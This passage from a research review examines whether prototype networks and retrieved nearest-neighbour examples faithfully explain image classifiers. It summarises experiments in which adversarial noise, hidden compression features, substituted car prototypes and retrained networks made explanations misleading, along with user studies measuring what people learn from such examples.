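| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The attack counted as successful if it moved the match for any one of the five prototypes to any other patch. An attack that specifically had to move a match from the head to the stomach would probably succeed less often. Adversarial training cut the success rate by about two thirds but also lowered accuracy by around 20 percentage points, which few people would accept in a bird classifier.

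The result shows that details people can't see can affect a patch's feature vector more than everything they can see. It doesn't mean that a head prototype's nearest neighbours in a normal pool will include stomachs, because ordinary photographs don't contain this kind of noise.

### Compression as a hidden feature

The other experiment used JPEG compression instead of specially designed noise. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed all the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species, chosen at random, to 20% quality and left the other species' images unchanged. A real collection could end up like this if the photographs of different species came from different sources.

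They then trained ProtoPNets in the usual way. For each correctly classified test photograph of a compressed species, they noted which prototype scored highest on the compressed version, then gave the network the original.

The two versions look nearly identical to a person, but in the published examples the prototype's score dropped sharply without the compression. The scores didn't all shrink by the same factor, and different prototypes ranked highest, so the network's explanation would have been different for what looks like the same picture. This refutes the second half of the assumption.

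| Encoder | Accuracy, test images compressed like the training images | Accuracy, original test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Only half the test images differ between the two columns. If accuracy on the other half stayed the same, accuracy on the species with compressed training images must have fallen from about 80% to somewhere between 9% and 18%. The networks had apparently learned to use compression to tell which half of the species a bird belonged to. This would also explain why they did better on the compressed test set than the ProtoPNets trained on ordinary photographs, which scored between 75.8% and 79.6%.

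The explanations did not show that the decision depended on compression. A reader who saw a prototype of a wing matched with another wing would have concluded that the network recognises wings, which may be true but is incomplete.

Hoffmann and colleagues partly remedied this by compressing each training image with a probability of 50%, whatever its species. With ResNet-18, accuracy was then 74.7% on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the original one. The prototypes' scores became much steadier but still varied. This remedy only works for differences that someone has thought of. To check a memory entry, one could resave the whole retrieval pool at several quality settings and see whether the entry's neighbours change.

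Hoffmann and colleagues present the paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They acknowledge that neural networks were already known to be vulnerable to both kinds of noise, and they find the result with designed noise unsurprising. They worry more about medical images than about birds, since anyone can see that a bird's stomach isn't its head, but few people could spot an equally absurd match in a scan.

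### Bird prototypes replaced with cars

In ProtoPNet and many of its successors, projection ties each prototype to a real training patch, which is the picture people see. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested how much it matters which pictures the prototypes come from, using ProtoViT, a newer network with a transformer encoder. Each of its prototypes consists of up to four small patches, and the score is the sum of their cosine similarities to patches in the input, so a perfect match scores 4.

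Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train ProtoViT on the CUB birds in the usual way.
2. Run a collection of car photographs through its encoder.
3. For each prototype, find the car patches with the most similar feature vectors and put those vectors in the prototype's place.
4. Retrain the last layer so that its weights suit the new prototypes.

They compared this matching procedure with a naive one, which is normal training with car photographs used in the projection stage. In ProtoViT, a prototype can move only to patches from its own class, so they assigned the cars to bird species at random. They also tried both procedures with 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species that are not in CUB. The table gives the accuracy on CUB test images, averaged over five runs.

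| Encoder | Original prototypes | Other birds, naive | Other birds, matched | Cars, naive | Cars, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 82.7% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

Replacing every bird prototype with parts of cars lowered the best encoder's score by only 1.5 percentage points and the smallest encoder's by 6.7. Matching worked much better than naive substitution, probably because it could draw on all the cars for each prototype instead of only the one in 200 or so assigned to its species.

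With CaiT, cars did as well as unfamiliar birds, but the car collection is several times larger and so offers more patches to choose from. The result therefore doesn't show that a car is as good a substitute for a bird as another bird is.

The network can still recognise birds because its decisions depend on where the prototypes lie in feature space, and the matched car patches lie close to the original positions. Many images lie near the same vector, and the choice of pool determines which one people see, much as BERT's neurons seemed to take on new meanings when the corpus changed.

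One prototype's nearest patches are black wings among the birds and black doors among the cars, and another's are orange in both. Someone who had labelled the second prototype "orange breast" might shorten the label to "orange" after seeing the car patches. The link is less obvious in other pairs, such as a bird's belly and a headlight. Baniecki and Biecek warn that interpretations of these pairs are guesses too, and they show only five of the 2,000 prototypes.

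The last layer may account for much of the high accuracy. Even naive substitution, with cars assigned to species at random, left accuracy between 68.6% and 77.1%. An image's similarities to any 2,000 reference points contain a lot of information about its feature vector, just as the distances to a few landmarks fix a position on a map. A useful control would be to replace the prototypes with random vectors and retrain the last layer. If accuracy stayed high, then what the prototypes show would matter little, for the original prototypes as well as the cars.

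Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". Their experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The original pictures come from the same birds that shaped the prototypes during training, so they could still be informative even if misleading ones can replace them. The experiment does show that high accuracy is no evidence that the pictures are informative.

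Networks without a projection stage, such as PIP-Net, are not vulnerable to this substitution. But Baniecki and Biecek also trained PIP-Nets to change their diagnosis of a medical image when a small mark is added, and the explanation often doesn't highlight the mark.

### What the strongest matches cannot determine

Another way to interpret part of a network is feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of a synthetic image until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove that such images can't guarantee an understanding of the unit, however skilfully people read them. The argument runs as follows:

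1. Treat the unit as a function that turns each image into a number. The reader knows which image gives the highest value and which gives the lowest, and knows both values.
2. If the reader understands the unit, they should be able to predict its value for a new image.
3. Someone who understands nothing can always guess the midpoint. If the values run from 0 to 10, a guess of 5 is never wrong by more than 5.
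4. Now imagine a series of images that changes gradually from the lowest-scoring one to the highest-scoring one. One possible unit stays at 0 for the first half of the series and then climbs to 10. Another climbs to 10 in the first half and stays there. The reader has the same information about both.
5. Halfway through the series, one unit has the value 0 and the other has 10. Any single guess is wrong by at least 5 for one of them, so no way of reading the extremes can guarantee a better result than guessing the midpoint.

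The reader can't even tell whether the value halfway is closer to the top or the bottom of the range. Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't help, because a ReLU network can reproduce both units exactly. Guarantees are possible only for much simpler functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

The argument extends to the most activating images in a dataset. Two units can have the same top ten images and respond very differently to everything else, including images quite similar to those ten. Geirhos and colleagues sketch this extension but do not fully prove it.

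A memory entry's score is a simple function of the feature vector, often a dot product with numbers that anyone can look up. People can't predict what feature vector the encoder will produce from an image, so the argument applies to the encoder and the entry together.

However, it applies only to readings based on extremes. A single measurement halfway through the series would distinguish the two units. This is a strong reason to include weaker matches, although a unit could still behave unexpectedly between the tested images.

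People predict activations well in some experiments, such as the one by Borowski and colleagues. This doesn't contradict the proof, because for every unit that a person predicts correctly from its extremes, some other unit has the same extremes and would make the prediction wrong. Training might rarely produce such misleading units. Geirhos and colleagues leave this open, but point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn.

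### Networks retrained to show different images

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, built networks with misleading top images. They retrained AlexNet, an image classifier, to keep its outputs the same but reduce how strongly each feature map in a chosen layer responded to the ten images that had activated it most.

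Changing a single feature map is easy, because switching it off lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. They therefore attacked all the feature maps in a layer at once. Switching them all off would not work, because the layer must still pass on enough information to classify the image.

In the examples shown for the fifth convolutional layer, new images replaced nearly all the previous top images. The retrained network's accuracy was 56.2%, less than half a percentage point below the original's. The top images also changed among validation photographs not used in the retraining, so the network had not simply memorised which pictures to suppress. Earlier layers were harder to manipulate, probably because they detect edges and colours that later layers depend on.

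In another version, they tried to make photographs of goldfish the top images for every feature map in the layer. Many feature maps then had several goldfish in their top ten, or only goldfish. The rank correlation between a feature map's original and new orderings of a large set of images was 0.65 on average, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Someone who looked only at the top ten would label such a feature map "goldfish", even though it still ranked most other images much as before.

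Nanfack and colleagues also considered a company that wants to hide a bias from an inspector. They retrained AlexNet so that 200 units associated with people responded more similarly to images of men and women. The units' top images became more balanced, which made the network look fairer to an inspector, but the gap between how often it recognised male and female baseball players narrowed only from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points.

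Feature visualisation could help expose such an attack. The synthetic images hardly changed when the top photographs did, and one of them still suggested cats when most of the top photographs showed goldfish. However, an attacker could perhaps alter both the synthetic images and the top photographs. Geirhos and colleagues gave a network a small extra circuit that detects synthetic images and responds to them differently. This let them change what feature visualisation shows for every unit in the last layer, while accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

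### Whether this matters for ordinary networks

One reply is that nobody tampers with most networks. Someone with full access to a network can defeat almost any method of inspecting it, but researchers usually read entries in networks they trained themselves. Geirhos and colleagues say their scenario may rarely be plausible and present it mainly as a proof of concept.

This reply works well against the retrained networks and the car prototypes, since neither would arise by accident. It is weaker when a regulator inspects a network that a company supplies, because the company controls the parameters and may have a reason to hide something.

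The JPEG experiment is the main counterexample, because nobody altered the network or searched for harmful noise. During ordinary training, the network learned a feature that people can barely see because it helped to predict the species. The researchers did make the link between compression and species perfect, by compressing every image of half the species. Links in real collections are probably weaker, and their effect on prototypes could be smaller. But medical images often differ by scanner or hospital, so a weaker link of this kind is easy to imagine.

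Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified network, Inception-V1. They measured how similarly its layers responded to real photographs of a class and to a synthetic image for the same class. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic image was no closer to those photographs than photographs of other classes were. This is a serious problem for feature visualisation but not for nearest neighbours, because retrieved photographs are real images and pass the test by definition.

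For an ordinary network, then, an entry's neighbours can still be a fair sample of what it matches in the pool. A more realistic danger is that the label will be incomplete, naming the visible property that the neighbours share but missing an invisible one.

### What lies outside the highlighted box

Ordinary prototype networks have a different problem even when the label is right, because pixels outside the box that ProtoPNet draws around a match also influence the prototype's score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this influence in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*.

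For each CUB test image, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew the smallest box containing the top 10% of its similarity values. They then searched for changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the prototype's score as much as possible. If the box showed everything that mattered, such changes would have no effect. They report four measures:

- **Location change** is 1 minus the overlap between the old box and the new one, where overlap means the area they share divided by the total area they cover.
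- **Activation change** is the percentage by which the prototype's highest score falls.
- **Rank change** is the number of additional prototypes from other species that now score higher.
- **Accuracy change** is the drop in classification accuracy, in percentage points.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
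| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |

ProtoPNet's average location change of 24% could mean that every box slid sideways by about 14% of its width, which would hardly matter to a reader. It could also mean that a quarter of the boxes jumped to a completely different part of the image while the rest stayed still.

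ProtoPNet's prototypes kept about three quarters of their score on average, even under the most damaging changes the search found. The box therefore seems to contain most of what matters in a typical image. However, changes outside it were still enough for an average of about 13 prototypes of other species to overtake the original. A stronger search might find worse changes, so these figures are lower bounds on the damage.

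A search for the worst case can reveal a dependence that the random noise used for the stability score would almost never expose.

Sacha and colleagues propose two remedies. One covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, so that the network can't rely on distant details. The other runs each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the matching region masked, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. The second remedy lengthens training by about 40%.

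With both remedies, ProtoPNet's location change fell to 8.5%, its activation change to 1.7% and its rank change to 1.6. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 76.5%, almost the same as before. Covering rectangles alone reduced the activation change to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. The remedies helped ProtoPool much less, and its location change stayed at 30%.

Adversarial training had lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy by about 20 points, so this improvement sacrifices much less accuracy. But it solves a narrower problem, because a prototype that depends only on pixels inside its box could still depend on how those pixels were compressed.

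### Newer tests and defences

Prototypes don't seem to make a network's answers harder to attack. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested a recent successor to ProtoPNet on images of ballots, against an attacker who could not see its parameters. Judged by accuracy alone, the network was as vulnerable as conventional ones, but someone who checked its explanations might still have noticed something odd.

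Other tests try to change the explanation without changing the network's answer. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) reports such a test on XSEC, a network that explains its own decisions, using data about phishing websites. XSEC's explanations changed less than those of LIME, a common method for explaining a network from its inputs and outputs. A stable explanation can still be wrong, since a network that always showed the same prototype would pass such a test perfectly.

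*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) instead presents a method for finding a set of facts about the feature vectors and prototypes that guarantees the network's prediction. Showing a few high-scoring prototypes doesn't establish that they were enough to determine that prediction. However, the guarantee doesn't establish what a prototype represents. A ProtoViT with car prototypes could in principle receive an equally valid explanation in terms of headlights and doors.

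The most direct defence against the noise that moved a head to the stomach is to limit how far a small change in the image can move its feature vector. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) does this for networks that assign an input to the class of its nearest prototype. An encoder is L-Lipschitz if a change of size η in the input moves the feature vector by at most L × η. If moving the feature vector by less than ε never changes the classifier's answer, then changing the input by less than ε/L never does either. For example, with ε = 2 and L = 4, no input change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer.

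The same reasoning shows that small enough noise does not change the location of a match. Suppose the head's feature vector is at distance 0.2 from a prototype and the stomach's is at distance 3, and the noise can move each vector by at most 1. The head's vector then stays within 1.2 of the prototype and the stomach's stays at least 2 away, so the head remains the best match.

To encourage this property, Khan and colleagues add random noise to the training images and penalise the encoder whenever the feature vector moves too far. Under a strong attack on handwritten digits, the resulting network still classified about 53% of images correctly, while the accuracy of all the networks without this training fell to almost zero. They describe this robustness as empirical rather than certified, because they check the limit on feature movement only at random samples during training and an attacker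 might find a point where it fails.

Even a perfect limit would guarantee only one direction of the original assumption, that nearly identical images stay close together in feature space. It wouldn't keep different images apart. An encoder that gave every image the same feature vector would satisfy any such limit, even though it would match cars with birds.

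## Experiments on what people learn from retrieved examples

Even if an entry's neighbours are a fair sample of what it matches, people may draw the wrong conclusion from them. To measure what people learn, researchers show them retrieved examples, ask a question about the network that has a known answer, and count how often they are right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, calls the benefit explanation utility:

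explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second term is needed because people can often guess well without any explanation. Asking participants whether the examples look convincing measures neither term.

### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Most of these experiments use units of image classifiers rather than memory entries. A unit here is one learned filter, and its activation is its average response across an image. Finding the images that activate a unit most is much like finding a key's nearest neighbours by dot product, so the results are relevant to memory entries too.

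In the two-choice test that Borowski and colleagues ran, participants who saw no examples were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Synthetic images raised this to 82% and natural photographs to 92%. With photographs, participants also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people varied how many examples they saw:

| Examples shown | Natural photographs | Synthetic images |
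|---|---|---|
| One that activates the unit strongly | 73% | 64% |
| Nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly | 91% | 72% |

A short gallery, such as MemDPC's three videos per entry, may therefore teach people much less than a longer one. Experts on image classifiers did no better than other participants. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and could not tell how the participants had done it. People can evidently pass this test even when no one could write down a label.

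Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. With natural photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Larger networks and networks trained on more data were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old.

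### What happens with less extreme test images

This test is easy because its two test images come from opposite ends of a unit's activation range. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues reserved the 180 most activating training images as examples and took the strongly activating test images from the next 20, so every such test image was in the top 0.016% of the 1.28 million training images.

They then repeated the experiment on two networks, keeping the same examples but using less extreme test images. When the test images came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. An image at the 99th percentile is still a strong match by ordinary standards, although about 12,800 training images activate the unit more. People did not reliably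 read the same units best in the easy test and the harder versions.

Someone can pass the easy test with the wrong label. Suppose a unit responds to large white areas, and its top nine photographs all show snow. A person who concludes "snow" will correctly choose a ski slope over a dark street, but will wrongly choose a snowy forest at dusk over a white kitchen. Only the second pair distinguishes "snow" from "large white areas", and a test built from extreme images will seldom include such a pair.

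Participants can also choose correctly by elimination, as in the corn example. The control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the most activating images with mid-ranking ones, and people were still right 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had seemed slightly easier to read in the original experiment, at 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 was further above its control score.

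### Finding the part of an image that matters

A reader who understands a unit should know which part of a photograph activates it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 online participants in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit, made two copies, and covered a different area of each with a square. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

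People were right 60% of the time without examples and 66% to 67% of the time with them, whether the examples were photographs, synthetic images or a mixture. The explanation utility was therefore only six or seven percentage points. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so inattention does not explain the low scores.

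The gain is much smaller than in the two-choice test because knowing the general subject is not enough. Someone who has seen nine images of dogs can choose a dog over a car, but may not know whether the unit responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole face.

The result also depends on the quality of the examples. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the task with 174 participants and found that a newer kind of synthetic image helped people more than the older kind. However, that experiment used units from the network's output layer, where each unit stands for a known class.

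*Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes two tasks, in which participants either click where they think a feature is active in a new photograph or describe the feature in their own words. Neither task includes a second image that participants could rule out. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six image networks. Participants saw nine strongly activating photographs, heatmaps showing where the feature was active in them, and a synthetic image. The analysis covers 377 people.

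On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect click, typical scores ranged from 71 to 86, depending on the network, so people could usually locate a feature at least roughly. Their confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

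The heatmaps probably helped, since people who see only whole images have to work out which part matters. The researchers also chose features that contributed most to the networks' classifications, so the scores are weak evidence about features the networks hardly use.

### Judging a prototype network's decisions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could use explanations to judge a network's predictions. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, covering two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two heatmap methods. The main tests used photographs of birds and left out the species names so participants had to rely on the explanations.

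In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct one, so guessing would score 25%. The table includes GradCAM, a common method that highlights the image areas that contributed to a prediction. The last column covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

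| Explanation | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Chose the correct species out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

ProtoPNet's prototypes carried some information, because people believed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. But the prototypes would be of limited practical use. If the network made 1,000 predictions and 80% were correct, people would believe about 586 of the 800 correct predictions and 107 of the 200 wrong ones. About 85% of the predictions they believed would be correct, compared with 80% of all predictions. About 70% of the predictions they rejected would also be correct.

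The distinction task may not measure whether people can spot errors. With GradCAM, participants could often tell which species the network had chosen (69.2%), which was the right answer whenever the network was right. When the network was wrong, they found the correct species only 26.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues did not run this second version with the prototype networks. ProtoPNet's 54.5% could therefore mean that people picked the species with the best matches, much as the network does, without being able to tell when those matches were misleading.

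Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks. Kim and colleagues take the lack of a significant negative correlation as evidence of a gap between people and the network, which implies that agreement would have produced a negative value.

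The evidence for a gap is weak for ProtoPNet. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are consistent with only ten data points, perhaps one for each of the ten prototypes in an explanation. With so few points, even a correlation of −0.6 would not be significant. The correlation of −0.52 is compatible with either no agreement or a fair amount of it.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises other parts of the design, because participants had to give fine-grained ratings of a vague idea, which people do inconsistently, and did not see the similarity scores the network uses. Kim and colleagues removed most technical details after pilot studies, because a full ProtoPNet explanation includes ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights. The results therefore apply to a simplified explanation, though perhaps one that ordinary users would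 be more willing to read.

### Confirmation bias

Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to trust a prediction because an explanation accompanies it. A person who sees a bird's wing next to a similar wing looks for reasons they match and usually finds some. People who read galleries are tempted to do the same once a caption has suggested a theme.

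HIVE can't show how much of this trust came from the explanations, because no group judged predictions without them. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because, without species names, its members would have had nothing to judge. Some participants may have assumed that computers are usually right. The 53.6% for ProtoPNet's wrong predictions is also close enough to 50% that participants may have been guessing.

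Still, *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to pretrained networks, reports a similar pattern. Users trusted correct predictions but had difficulty identifying wrong ones. In a second study, participants saw explanations for the two most probable classes and were asked which one the network had predicted. They did better than chance. Prototypes can therefore help people tell which class a network predicted without helping them recognize when the prediction is wrong.

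The HIVE participants seem to have overestimated their understanding. On a five-point scale, they rated it at 3.8 after the task and 3.5 once they had seen their scores. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse. They still valued explanations. On average, they would choose a network without explanations over one with them only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points for a high-risk one.

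### Nearest neighbours as decision aids

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared people who received explanations with a group that received none. Their 320 participants saw a photograph, the label a classifier had given it and the classifier's confidence, then accepted or rejected the label. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three nearest training photographs from the predicted class, measured by Euclidean distance in the classifier's last convolutional layer.

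Every participant had already read a definition of the class and seen three random photographs of it, so any benefit from the neighbours had to come from their closeness to the new photograph, not just from showing participants what the class looks like.

| Photographs | Confidence only | GradCAM heatmap | Three nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, many kinds of object | 72.4% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
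| Dog breeds | 61.7% | 60.6% | 57.2% |

The neighbours helped participants judge the classifier's labels for everyday objects but made them worse at judging labels for dog breeds. In one example, the classifier had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could see that the label was wrong. With dogs, the nearest photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and participants who did not know the breeds could not tell the two apart.

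The mix of photographs also affects these scores. The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly. Another third were ordinary photographs that it had labelled wrongly, and the rest contained adversarial noise that made it fail. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any of the three groups scored with dogs. Participants did not know how common errors were, so they could not have chosen this strategy.

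Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on the original collections, where most labels are correct and there is no adversarial noise. In this setting, the neighbours helped with dogs as well. People who saw neighbours were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for a simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence level. People who didn't see neighbours did worse than the rule. On ImageNet, the rule scored 80.8%, people who saw confidence scores got 84.8%, and people who saw neighbours got about four points more than that.

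Confirmation bias could explain why the neighbours helped with ordinary dogs but hurt with adversarial ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw explanations generally accepted more of the classifier's labels. Accepting more labels improves a person's score when the classifier is usually right and lowers it when the classifier is always wrong, even if the person has become no better at telling correct labels from incorrect ones.

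Six machine-learning researchers who used neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and five who used GradCAM were right 68.0%. The difference is in the same direction as in the ImageNet result, but eleven people are too few for it to be conclusive.

In HIVE, by contrast, participants did better with GradCAM than with prototypes, but they had a different task. They compared four explanations without class names, so a heatmap could reveal which species the network predicted. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people knew the proposed name and had to judge whether it was right. The retrieved photographs gave them something to compare with the new one, while a heatmap often just highlighted the main object.

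People did not have to explain the network in either case. The classifier had made its decision without using the three neighbours, and a photograph of a lorikeet can reveal a wrong label whatever caused the error. A collection of well-chosen reference photographs might have helped just as much.

### Newer tests of learned prototypes

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with a program that drives a car in a video game. Twenty-five people saw prototypes, which were typical situations for each of the program's actions, and another 25 saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the program would fail, without making them more confident overall. This is encouraging because, in HIVE, people did worst on failures. The task may have been easier, though, since each prototype showed a whole situation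 and the action the program would take.

*ProDG* (2026) describes a simpler test in which participants chose between an explanation built from the classes that an image activated most and one built from random classes. They did better than chance on ImageNet, but someone could pass this test by noticing that one set of pictures contains animals and the other contains furniture.

Another way to test prototypes is to ask people to repair a network. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) planted misleading patches in training photographs of birds, trained a ProtoPNet on those photographs, and asked people to find and remove the prototypes that had learned the patches. This task has a definite answer, unlike the study in which Michalski and colleagues let people split prototypes that looked mixed. The researchers listed 27 of the 1,509 prototypes as clearly affected. However, they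 made the list by looking at each prototype and its three most similar training patches, so the answer key relies on the same kind of reading as the test. The list could omit a prototype that responded partly to a planted patch and partly to a wing.

The experiment that comes closest to testing memory entries is in *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026). The network has a bank of 1,024 learned prototypes and is trained without class labels. It compares each part of an image with the prototypes by Euclidean distance, selects up to 16 prototypes for the whole image, and assigns each location to the closest of these. Unlike in MemDPC, resemblance therefore largely determines which prototypes the network uses.

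The researchers showed 120 people examples for prototypes from three networks, DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM, using photographs of birds, cars and other objects. For each prototype, participants chose which of four regions in a new image matched it. They were right 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, while guessing would give 25%. If participants guessed whenever they did not know, they recognised the right region in about 59%, 47% and 37% of cases.

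This is good evidence that people can learn from examples where such a prototype will match. It doesn't show how much of their success depended on training the prototypes, because all three sets were learned and there was no comparison with random vectors. Choosing among four regions can also be easy with an imprecise label, since a person who thinks "wheel" and one who thinks "dark circle" would usually pick the same part of a car.

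Participants also did not predict how a prototype affects the output. Pardyl and colleagues measured this separately by removing prototypes from an image's description and recording how much the predicted class's score fell. The four most important prototypes accounted for 56% to 100% of the total fall.

### What each task measures

The results are consistent with each other if retrieved examples usually give people a rough idea of the subject. That is enough to tell a strong match from an unrelated image, but often not to rank moderate matches or identify the detail that matters. A rough idea can also help someone make a practical decision even when the explanation of the network is wrong. An explanation can be very wrong while the network still works, as with the bird classifier with car prototypes, which still recognised birds when the pictures in its explanations showed car doors.

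| Task | Result with examples | Comparison | What people need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more activating of two extreme images | 92% | about 50% without examples | Roughly what the strongest matches have in common |
| Choose which covered copy activates the unit more | 66–67% | 60% without examples | Which part of the image matters |
| Choose the correct species from four ProtoPNet explanations | 54.5% | 25% by guessing | Which prototypes match best |
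| Accept or reject a label, ImageNet | 76.1% | 72.4% with confidence only | Whether the photograph belongs to the class |
| Accept or reject a label, dogs | 57.2% | 61.7% with confidence only | How similar breeds differ |
| Match a DisParQ prototype to one of four regions | 69% | 25% by guessing | Which part of an object the prototype matches |

There appears to be no published experiment in which people read the neighbours of entries like MemDPC's slots or a transformer's keys and then predict how strongly the network will use those entries for new inputs. In the studies by Geva and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues, experts described patterns when labelling keys, but nobody then asked people to make predictions from those descriptions. *Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) uses automatic measures, such as visual similarity to the input, to evaluate the prototypes its network retrieves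 from a memory.

Such an experiment would draw entries at random and show one group the entries' neighbours, a second group the neighbours of random vectors, and a third group nothing. All three groups would predict the addressing weights for new inputs from the whole range, including near misses. They could also predict how the output would change if the network used the entry more. For MemDPC, people might be good at predicting which videos resemble an entry but bad at predicting when the network uses it.

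Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with their two-choice task would cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing all 1,024 of MemDPC's entries would cost about $3,700 per group, although predicting weights across the whole range would probably take people longer than the two-choice task. As a rough guide, the 21 initial participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) took 25 minutes on average to name two features, each from five top images, and then score parts of ten new images for each feature.
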